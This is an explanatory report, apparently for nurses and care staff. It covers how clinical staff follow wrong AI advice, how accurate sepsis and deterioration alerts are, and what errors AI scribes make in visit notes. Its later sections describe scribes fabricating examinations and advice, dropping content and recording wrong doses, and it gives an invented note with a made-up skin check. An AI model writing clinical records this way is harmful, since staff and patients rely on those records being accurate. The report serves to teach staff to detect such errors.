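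These experiments exaggerate how many errors reach nurses on a ward, but they may underestimate the share of those errors that nurses follow. A nurse whose software has been right all month has much less reason to check its next recommendation than someone who has just been told that six of the last ten were wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable.

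The experiments also removed most of what makes frontline staff a useful check on AI advice. Participants couldn't touch the skin around the wound, ask the patient how she felt or call a colleague over. On the other hand, nobody interrupted them, and they lost at most some points for a mistake. It is hard to say which differences matter more. None of the three experiments compared AI advice with the same advice from a colleague, so they may partly have measured a readiness to defer to any confident second opinion.

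The rates are therefore poor estimates of what happens at work. The evidence that wrong advice makes people's judgement worse is much stronger, because this happened in both the Ohio State experiment and the wound study, which used different tasks and software.

### A prediction can change how staff see the patient

Morey and his colleagues write in AI Frontiers that participants in their experiment could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They think that seeing the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants stopped trying once the computer gave them an answer, or consciously handed the decision to the software.

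The article describes an imaginary nurse on a night shift whose dashboard labels a surgical patient "low risk". The patient's heart rate has been rising slowly for hours, but the nurse notices only after his oxygen has dropped sharply. Someone who has read "low risk" can easily take each slightly higher reading for normal variation. With no label, or a "high risk" one, she might have seen the same readings as a trend.

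*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with student teachers. Those who judged a classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow misleading advice. The paper argues that early advice can draw people's attention to particular details of a case, and so affect how they understand the problem as well as how they answer. Classroom scenarios differ greatly from intensive care, but the result gives some support to the advice to look at the patient before opening the score.

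However, concern ratings alone can't prove this explanation. Suppose a nurse would rate her concern about a patient at 8 on her own, but settles on 4 after seeing that the AI puts the risk at 5%. She may have stopped noticing the danger signs, or she may have noticed them all and compromised between her opinion and the software's. To tell which happened, researchers would have to ask participants which signs they had seen, or track where they looked.

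The vignette study suggests that some people sense a problem but follow the advice anyway. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. Their doubts may have been real but too weak to act on. Participants rated their trust after deciding, on the same screen, so they may also have adjusted their trust to fit their decision.

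Nurses who don't notice the error need to form their own view before they see the AI's advice, while those who notice it but don't trust their doubts need to know that they are allowed to act on them.

### Explanations do not reliably help

There is only weak evidence that showing people the software's reasons helps them avoid following wrong advice. It should help if they follow wrong advice because they can't see how the software reached it.

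In the Ohio State experiment, the markings on the patient's data were a kind of explanation. Adding them to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Rayo said in the university's release that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Markings alone influenced people in the same directions as the percentage, but less strongly. The university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) warns, based on this finding, that explanations are not a guaranteed fix.

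The other direct tests involve doctors, students and lay people. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues made an AI model systematically wrong and gave it to hospital clinicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* notes that regulatory guidance had called for AI models to include explanations, but that the researchers saw little data on whether these reduced errors. In this experiment, the explanations were visual and accompanied the image. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The flawed model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

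Some explanations make people check AI advice less. In a 2024 experiment, physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice, and some of them also saw a mark on the suspicious spot. According to DOTmed's *Incorrect AI advice influences diagnostic decisions* (2024), physicians who saw the mark agreed with the AI more often and spent less time considering its advice. When the advice was right, they were also faster and more accurate. But the mark draws attention to one place, and a physician who finds something plausible there may not look at the rest of the X-ray.

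Written explanations may be even more persuasive. A study in Nature Medicine in August 2026 asked lay people and primary care physicians to judge pictures of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% when the AI gave a wrong answer alone, and by 21.1% when it added an explanation. When the AI was right, explanations helped lay people more than the answer alone did, so the explanations made them follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

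The physicians in the same study were harder to mislead. Adding explanations to the AI's answer did not significantly change their accuracy, but their confidence tracked their accuracy better. They apparently knew enough to notice when an explanation didn't match the picture.

Nobody has run this comparison with nurses or care workers. They would probably resemble the physicians on subjects they know well and the lay people on subjects they don't. An experienced wound nurse can check an explanation about maceration against what she knows. A care worker who asks a chatbot why a resident's new tablets might be making him drowsy often doesn't know enough to check the answer, and may find it convincing simply because it includes an explanation.

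### Fluent wording

An AI's explanation may persuade people partly because it is well written, not only because of the reasons it gives. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on doctors' reasoning with AI, Sánchez (2026) treats the idea that fluent text makes wrong advice more believable as plausible but not directly tested.

The closest evidence comes from students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. In EndoAI (2026), they answered diagnostic questions with no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from accurate facts, and the researchers kept all the explanations similar in length and format. Students got 21% of the questions right without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Both kinds of explanation made them more confident.

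The students found these questions very hard and were mostly wrong even without AI, so the effect could be much smaller for someone working within her own competence. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, because it occurred whether the explanation was true or false. Feeling surer after reading an AI-written paragraph is therefore very little evidence that the paragraph is correct.

None of these studies presented the same false claim in both polished and clumsy sentences, which would be needed to isolate the effect of fluency. People may have been persuaded by the arguments, and the polish may have made no difference.

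### Checking takes time

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they are handling many tasks at once or are at the end of a shift. It also reports that people are most inclined to accept automated guidance when it says a case is normal. This is a problem when nurses are busy, because a message that nothing is wrong lets them move on to the next patient.

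Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. Staff can measure a pulse again in a minute, but confirming a predicted risk of deterioration may mean reading two days of notes, examining the patient and finding a doctor, and the answer may still not be clear until the next morning.

Skipping a check can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes two minutes and the software is wrong once in 20 outputs. A nurse who checks everything spends 40 minutes for each error she finds, which is worthwhile only if the errors could do serious harm. False alarms make checking harder to justify because they take up time that staff could use for it.

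Workload doesn't fully explain why staff follow wrong advice. Kücking and colleagues designed their 2024 wound study to exclude workload, time pressure and complicated software. Participants had one simple task, and they still agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations. Giving staff more time would probably reduce errors, but some would remain.

It is not known how much more often nurses follow wrong AI advice under time pressure. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit. But the two groups also saw different cases, so the researchers rightly did not attribute any difference to the time limit.

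### Experience protects only partly

In the best-known test of how experience affects responses to wrong AI advice, very experienced radiologists made fewer errors than novices but were still wrong more than half the time. Nobody has run an equivalent test with nurses. In the 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced 46%.

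The veterans resisted the wrong advice about twice as well as the beginners, but they still lost nearly half their accuracy. This was one small experiment with simulated advice. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

For nurses, knowing the particular subject seems to matter more than years in the job. In the 2025 wound study, Kücking and colleagues found that a formal wound qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis predicted accuracy, but work experience did not once they accounted for qualifications and other characteristics. In the 2026 analysis, longer experience did go with more correct decisions overall, and Tajima took this as support for assuming in his simulation that experienced nurses rely less on AI. However, the abstract of the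 2026 analysis gives no separate figure for experienced staff who received wrong recommendations, so it doesn't show whether they were better at resisting them.

The Ohio State researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake. This doesn't contradict the German results. A nurse with 20 years on a surgical ward may have had little training in wound edges, and may be no better at catching wrong advice about them than a new colleague who has just passed the certificate. General knowledge of AI isn't always enough either, since physicians with AI training also followed wrong advice in a trial.

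People's own skill seems to be the best protection against wrong AI advice, so losing it would be serious. Sánchez describes a study of doctors looking for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI became routine, their detection rate when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Nobody has tested whether nurses who stop assessing pressure ulcer risk themselves become worse at it.

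### Rejecting good advice

Staff can also do harm by ignoring software that is right. In the vignette study, participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones. The 16% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. But when software is right far more often than wrong, rejecting its correct advice can cause more errors than accepting its wrong advice. If software is right in 95 of 100 cases, rejecting 16% of the right outputs produces about 15 errors, while accepting half of the wrong ones produces two or three.

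Alqaisi and colleagues cite a review in which 62% of nurses were unsure about trusting AI recommendations. But the experiments show that people who doubt a recommendation may still accept it.

Doctors sometimes seem to benefit too little from good software. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who could consult GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, or asked the wrong questions and never seen them. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that reluctance to follow algorithms appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The people best able to spot errors may therefore also be the most likely to reject correct advice.

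Epocrates also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Working together improved the results when people alone did better than the model, but adding a person made the results worse when the model alone did better. This casts doubt on human checking as an automatic safeguard, although few of those tasks would have resembled washing, feeding or examining a patient.

The wound studies allow a rough estimate of how often AI advice must be correct to help staff, who were right 79% of the time without it. In the invented example used above to explain the odds, staff are right 94% of the time after correct advice and 60% after incorrect advice. With those figures, if half of the advice is correct, staff are right 77% of the time, about the same as without AI, which fits the finding that AI made no clear difference overall. If 90% of the advice is correct, they are right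 about 91% of the time. The advice improves their accuracy only if the software is right in more than about 56% of cases.

On these figures, a nurse who refused to use a reasonably good wound app would make about twice as many mistakes as one who used it imperfectly. But when the app is wrong, a nurse's chance of making the right diagnosis falls from 79% without it to 60% with it.

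## How can staff tell that an alert or risk score is misleading?

How much a nurse can trust an alert depends on both how common the event is and how good the software is. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, and uses software to predict which ones. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

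| | Will deteriorate | Won't deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alerts, 40 are right, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are right) is about 30%. False alerts outnumber true ones because 10% of 950 patients (95) is more than 80% of 50 (40).

Software can still be useful when seven out of ten of its alerts are false alarms. A patient's chance of deteriorating is 5% before the alert and 30% after it. If checking a patient takes five minutes, staff who check only the flagged patients spend about 17 minutes for each deteriorating patient they find, compared with 100 minutes if they check all 1,000 patients.

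Ten patients, one in five of those who deteriorate, do so without any alert. A patient with no alert has about a 1.2% chance of deteriorating, which is reassuring if he also looks well. But that figure is an average over all 865 patients with no alert, most of whom show no alarming signs. It greatly understates the risk for a patient who is visibly getting worse, like the one in Limongi's example, whose novice nurse waited because the system had flagged nothing.

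The same software produces a larger share of false alerts where fewer patients deteriorate. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, it would flag 8 of them and 99 patients who were not, so fewer than 8% of its alerts would be right. A nurse who moved from an acute ward to a rehabilitation ward could easily conclude that the software had got worse.

### Epic's sepsis model

The sepsis model in the US company Epic's electronic record system is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

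The first version did much worse than the invented software above. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model alerted in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

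Sepsis was only slightly less common in stays without an alert (5.4%) than in all stays (6.6%). In the invented example, by contrast, the risk is 5% overall and 1.2% without an alert.

Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy as the chance that a patient who develops the condition has a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would get this right 50% of the time. The Michigan team measured 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes to identify cases and dated onset from when clinicians intervened. He thought this definition meant little to a hospital or its patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

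Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low limit, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and said nurses and ward doctors should have a higher one, which gives fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases even at the low limit, and a higher limit would make it miss more. Epic's better point was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, though that is one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

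Epic also cites studies of patient outcomes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* mentions a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a company spokesperson refers to patients getting antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and having 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. These results don't necessarily contradict the Michigan study, because a hospital that introduces a sepsis alert may also improve how its staff treat sepsis, which could save lives even if the alert is mediocre.

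Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three Boston-area hospitals without training it on local records.

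| Study | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems and at every alert threshold, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were using the first, so nurses who want to know how far to trust a sepsis alert should first ask which version their hospital uses.

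The table counts each patient once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of the positive predictions were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. If each alert took five minutes, staff would spend about two hours on alerts for every correct one.

Some of these false alerts are still useful. Epic points out that its model also flags patients who are deteriorating for reasons other than sepsis. Definitions of sepsis also vary. Dutta and colleagues counted from 2,366 to 5,832 cases among the same patients, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

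### What a nurse can check at the bedside

The most obvious warning sign is a score that contradicts what the nurse sees. Nogueira and Gleason's opinion piece *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* describes a patient recovering from an operation. An algorithm flagged her as high-risk because of subtle changes in her vital signs, but her nurse could see that her colour, breathing and alertness had improved since the day before. The nurse also knew that the patient was anxious about going home and that her heart usually beat slightly fast.

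This is good evidence against the alert because the nurse could explain the readings. The patient looking well is weaker evidence. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, correct alerts typically came two to ten hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system, and many of those patients presumably still looked well. If a patient looks well but nothing explains the alert, it makes sense to repeat the observations sooner than planned.

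The decision is easier when a patient looks ill but has a low score. The nurse should act on what she sees, because he may be one of the ten the software missed. An alert can also be right about the condition when the standard treatment is wrong for the patient, as with the woman with failing kidneys whose nurse refused to give her fluids.

A nurse can also check whether the values behind the score are correct, recent and complete. At Mass General Brigham, the model treated a missing entry for supplemental oxygen as if the patient were breathing ordinary air. Suppose a man is getting oxygen through a mask and nobody has charted it. His oxygen level of 95% looks normal in the record, although he needs the mask to reach it, and his risk score may be too low.

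Similarly, the second version of Epic's sepsis model can't give reliable scores in the first hour after arrival unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. A nurse receiving a new patient should not be reassured by a low score until the blood count is back.

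Measuring devices can also be wrong. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, sometimes show a normal level when the true level is low, and they are less accurate on darker skin. Nogueira and Gleason cite research in which nurses were 48% more likely to record contacting a doctor or other provider in the four hours before a low level that the oximeter missed. These nurses seem to have noticed a problem while the reading still looked normal.

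Some conditions begin with signs that the software doesn't measure. The nurse can ask whether any sensor or entry in the record would capture the first sign she would expect to see. BioButton, the chest sensor that UC Davis Health tried out, could not detect the slurred speech of an early stroke. According to *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, the sensor reports heart and breathing rates only while the patient is at rest. A restless, confused patient, who may need watching most, would therefore produce fewer readings.

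An alert or score may also mislead because the software works less well for some patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The second version's performance also varies between departments. Dutta and colleagues tested how well it ranked patients by their risk of sepsis in the next eight hours. It scored 90% in the emergency department, 82% on the wards and 76% in intensive care. A ward nurse therefore has more reason to doubt an alert than an emergency department nurse who sees the same one.

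Alerts can become misleading when the patients change but the software does not. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts rose sharply at the start of the pandemic, even though cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. No single nurse could have measured this, but a sudden rise in alerts across a ward is worth reporting.

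Finally, an alert may only repeat what staff already know. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood).

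The researchers suspect that the model's scores reflected the clinicians' own suspicions. A doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, these orders enter the record, and the score rises. A nurse can check whether the tests or treatment came before the alert. If they did, the alert may well be right, but she shouldn't count it as a second opinion. The second version seems much less prone to this problem. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, its accuracy fell only slightly when they used only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion.

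Epic's sepsis scores are easy to misread. They run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, the second version of the model needed an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With those thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so an agency nurse who works at several hospitals needs to learn what the scores mean at each one.

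### BioButton at two hospitals

UC Davis Health had high hopes for BioButton, a sensor that took up to one set of readings a minute. In a joint announcement with the hospital, the manufacturer, BioIntelliSense (2023), called the programme for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients "transformational". David Lubarsky, who ran the health system, wanted to watch patients continuously but disturb their rest only when the readings gave a reason to. Prediction was still partly an ambition at the launch, and another hospital leader, Jason Adams, hoped the data would help develop AI that "may eventually anticipate bad outcomes".

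Melissa Beebe, the nurse who found the notifications too vague, was also a union representative. She told Scientific American that she had asked for a formal discussion before the launch, as the union's contract allowed, and that managers seemed to regard nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. One of those questions was how quickly nurses had to respond to an alert. Nurses needed to know this before the first alert arrived so that they could decide whether to finish a medication round before responding.

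Beebe and the hospital gave similar reasons for dropping BioButton after the pilot, but neither said how many alerts were right or wrong. The hospital had at least kept its existing monitors running, so it could compare them with BioButton without depending on the new device.

Houston Methodist in Texas uses the same sensor and is much happier with it. KFF Health News' *Forget Ringing the Button for the Nurse* reports that nearly all the hospital's patients outside intensive care wear one. Alerts go first to nurses and technicians in a control room, who check the patient's record and decide whether to contact the ward. They can often dismiss an alert easily. Hospital officials say BioButton has improved care and reduced bedside nurses' workload. A nurse manager said the staff love it, though some nurses fear it will replace them.

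The control room may explain much of the difference, because it spares ward nurses many of the false alerts. But on the morning of the reporter's visit, one technician was watching 446 patients. Although control-room staff can make a video call to a patient's room, she could hardly look in on patients who had not triggered an alert.

Continuous monitoring can also reduce how often nurses see their patients. At Houston Methodist, nurses can take routine vital signs every eight hours instead of every four. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* reports that several units similarly lengthened the overnight interval from four hours to between six and eight. This saved about four hours of work per nursing shift, and patients probably slept better. But a nurse who takes a blood pressure also hears whether the patient's speech is slurred. If she comes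 half as often, the hospital depends more on the sensor for patients whose early signs the sensor can't detect.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond more slowly, or stop responding, after many alerts that require no action. Nogueira and Gleason describe a home health nurse, Maria, whose tablet flagged a patient with heart failure because he had gained three pounds and his blood pressure was up. She hurried over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of eating his daughter's dumplings. After three false alarms in a month, Maria admitted that she had begun to delay her response.

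Three false alarms are poor evidence that a system is useless, although her reaction is understandable. If 30% of alerts are right, as in the invented example, the chance that three in a row are false is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The alert about the dumplings was also reasonable. Rapid weight gain in heart failure can mean that fluid is building up, and Maria had to go and see him to find out that it probably wasn't.

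The burden of false alerts depends on what staff must do about each alert, as well as on the share that are false. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. If he is right, these alerts are far more accurate than those from any version of Epic's sepsis model. He complained that hospital policy required bedside staff to assess every alert, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with the care team.

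Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after the first one, which reduces interruptions but can hide the alert that matters. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute at the Boston hospitals. The model's ability to rank patients hour by hour fell from 62% to 53%, close to chance. The researchers think early false alerts silenced later ones that came nearer the onset of sepsis. Early alerts were common, with 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours high enough to trigger one, compared with less than 3% afterwards.

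A nurse who dismisses an alert needs to know whether this mutes further alerts, and for how long. If it does, she should set a time to check the patient again, because the absence of a second alert gives her no information. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend muting but note that it can't make alerts more accurate. They suggest that bedside checks by nurses or short team meetings could help separate true alerts from false ones.

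### A trial in which warnings saved lives

A trial of an early warning system called CONCERN suggests that ignoring alerts altogether could put patients at risk. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients whose care teams had the system were over 35% less likely to die than patients who had usual care.

The CONCERN software looks for signs in the record that a nurse is worried. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples. A nurse may measure a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires only every six. Or she may withhold a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. Every hour, the software analyses the previous 24 hours of records and gives the patient a green, yellow or red score. Nurses, doctors and other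 prescribers see the colour in their patient list and can click on it to see which factors produced it and how the score has changed over up to three days.

The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays at two sites. The researchers randomised groups of patients rather than individuals, because staff can't easily use a score for one patient and ignore it for the next. Besides the fall in deaths, the average stay was more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Patients in the CONCERN group were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, presumably because staff recognised sooner that they needed it. Columbia University reports that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

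The 35% is a relative reduction. If 20 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, it would mean 7 fewer deaths, and if only 5 would have, about 2 fewer. The published plan was to compare hospital units over time, but so many patients moved between units that the researchers compared individual patients instead. That is a sensible reason for the change, and they kept the original outcomes. Staff also received training, pocket cards and posters about the score, and some of the benefit may have come from these drawing attention to deteriorating patients.

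The trial did not measure how often staff dismissed a yellow or red score, so it can't directly show how much harm each dismissal does. But a score can only help save someone if staff act on it, so if the system as a whole prevented deaths, a ward that ignored it would probably have lost most of that benefit.

CONCERN and Epic's first version both used the suspicions of staff. CONCERN succeeded where Epic's version looked weak because it used nurses' suspicions, which enter the record earlier than doctors'. By the time a doctor has ordered a blood culture, the team is already acting. A nurse's extra checks come earlier, and her colleagues may not know about them. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the idea behind CONCERN, notes that staff rarely look at the concerns nurses document, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before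 the vital signs change. That nurse may learn little from a red score, but it can alert the doctor and the nurse on the next shift.

The same design gives staff a reason to be careful with a green score. The software depends on nurses noticing a change and responding to it. If a nurse has no time for extra checks, or is too inexperienced to see that a patient needs them, the score may stay green while the patient gets worse.

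## How can staff find errors in text written by AI?

A risk score is a single claim about a patient, but an AI-written visit note may contain twenty or thirty claims. Staff on a busy shift can't check them all with equal care, so they need to know which errors to expect and which could harm the patient.

### Kinds of error in visit notes

Most of the research concerns AI scribes, programs that draft a visit note from a recorded conversation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at UC Davis Health in which physicians checked AI drafts from their own clinic visits for errors. Some drafts contained fabrications, such as advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, mentions notes that document examinations nobody carried out.

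Other drafts left out information. One omitted what the patient had said about weight loss and fatigue, and another left out a CT scan the physician had discussed.

A scribe also has to identify who is talking. If a visiting daughter says she takes two sleeping tablets a night, the note may say that her mother takes them. In a similar case at UC Davis, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

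Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured how often an AI transcript attributes words to the wrong speaker. They recorded 12 consultations between medical students and people playing patients, and compared physicians' hand-typed transcripts with those from NotebookLM, a Google program that uses a language model. In an average consultation of 2,226 words, the program attributed 48 words to the wrong speaker and confused the speakers' turns 15 times. About five of those 15 mistakes changed the meaning.

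If the software drops the "not" from "I'm not managing the stairs", the note will say that the resident is managing them. Nolan and Burke didn't count lost negations separately, but the program dropped 51 words per consultation and replaced 22 with other words. It got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong, compared with 1.9% of the students'. In all, about 19 errors per consultation changed the meaning of a word or phrase. When the researchers re-recorded six of the conversations with a nearby microphone and no one talking over anyone else, the number fell to about 10. A softly spoken resident in a lounge with the television on would probably be harder to transcribe than these patients.

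Scribes can also record the wrong drug or dose. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record people's medicines. The scribe recorded a 145 mg product as 160 mg, and it replaced one of the two drugs in a combined product with a different drug. A wrong unit can cause a far larger error. If a note gave someone's 100 microgram dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as 100 milligrams, staff who followed it would give a thousand times the right dose.

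Some errors begin before the software is involved. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in which the interpreter mistranslated or left out something the patient said, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A note can therefore match the interpreter's words exactly and still misreport what the patient said.

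### Error rates

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers, mentions reported fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in medical summaries. These rates come from different software and different methods of counting.

Three studies described in other papers show the lower end of the range. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* summarises tests in which Song and colleagues (2025) and Grolleau and colleagues (2026) counted errors per document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups.

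| Study | Software and task | What researchers counted | Fabricated or wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Commercial scribe, clinic notes | 356 notes | 11.5% fabricated | 18% |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, clinical summaries | 100 summaries | 2% fabricated | 25% |
| Song and colleagues | Model based on Llama 3 8B, clinical notes | 50 notes | 1 fabrication | 6 omissions |
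| Asgari and colleagues | Language models in 18 set-ups, clinical notes | Sentences | 1.47% fabricated | 3.45% |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | Scribe with video, medication histories | 2,160 items | 1.7% wrong | 0.5% |

An error rate per sentence looks much smaller than the rate per note. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being a fabrication, a note of 20 sentences has about a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰). This calculation assumes errors are spread evenly. They probably cluster in some notes, which would make the share of affected notes smaller.

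Omissions were more common than fabrications in the first four studies. The scribe with video was the exception, perhaps because a medication history has the same items to fill in every time and the camera could record the labels. Fabrications may be more dangerous when they occur. The UC Davis physicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, and put 9 of the 41 fabrications in the two most serious categories, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. Altogether, 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) had an error that serious.

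The UC Davis figures come from July and August 2024, so a current scribe may well do better. But the physicians judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They couldn't report a remark as missing if they had forgotten it, so the true share of notes with missing content was probably above 18%.

Staff also leave information out of the notes they write. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* points out that missing data is already common in intensive care documentation. A fair test would therefore compare AI text with the note a tired nurse would have written at the end of her shift, but few of these studies did this.

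None of the figures in the table comes from nursing notes or care plans. In *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 42 studies of language models in nursing, only two of which concerned systems for nursing records. The 17 studies that tested general-purpose models without adaptation found serious gaps in accuracy and nursing knowledge. There seems to be no published error rate for AI-written care plans, although care workers already use chatbots to draft them.

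### A note with two errors

Take an invented home visit. Amina, a care worker, spends half an hour with Doris, who is 84, while a phone records them for an AI scribe. Doris has eaten her porridge. Her left knee is stiff, but no worse than last week. She mentions that she coughed on her tea twice yesterday and had to put the cup down, and then she talks about her grandson's wedding. Amina helps her wash her face and hands and put on a cardigan. The scribe produces this note:

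> Doris was in good spirits and had eaten her porridge. Assisted with washing and dressing. Heels and lower back checked, skin intact. Left knee stiff, no change since last week. Looking forward to her grandson's wedding.

The sentence about Doris's skin is made up, since Amina never saw Doris's heels or back. Care notes often include a skin check, so a language model is likely to include one. The next care worker may read it and decide she doesn't need to look.

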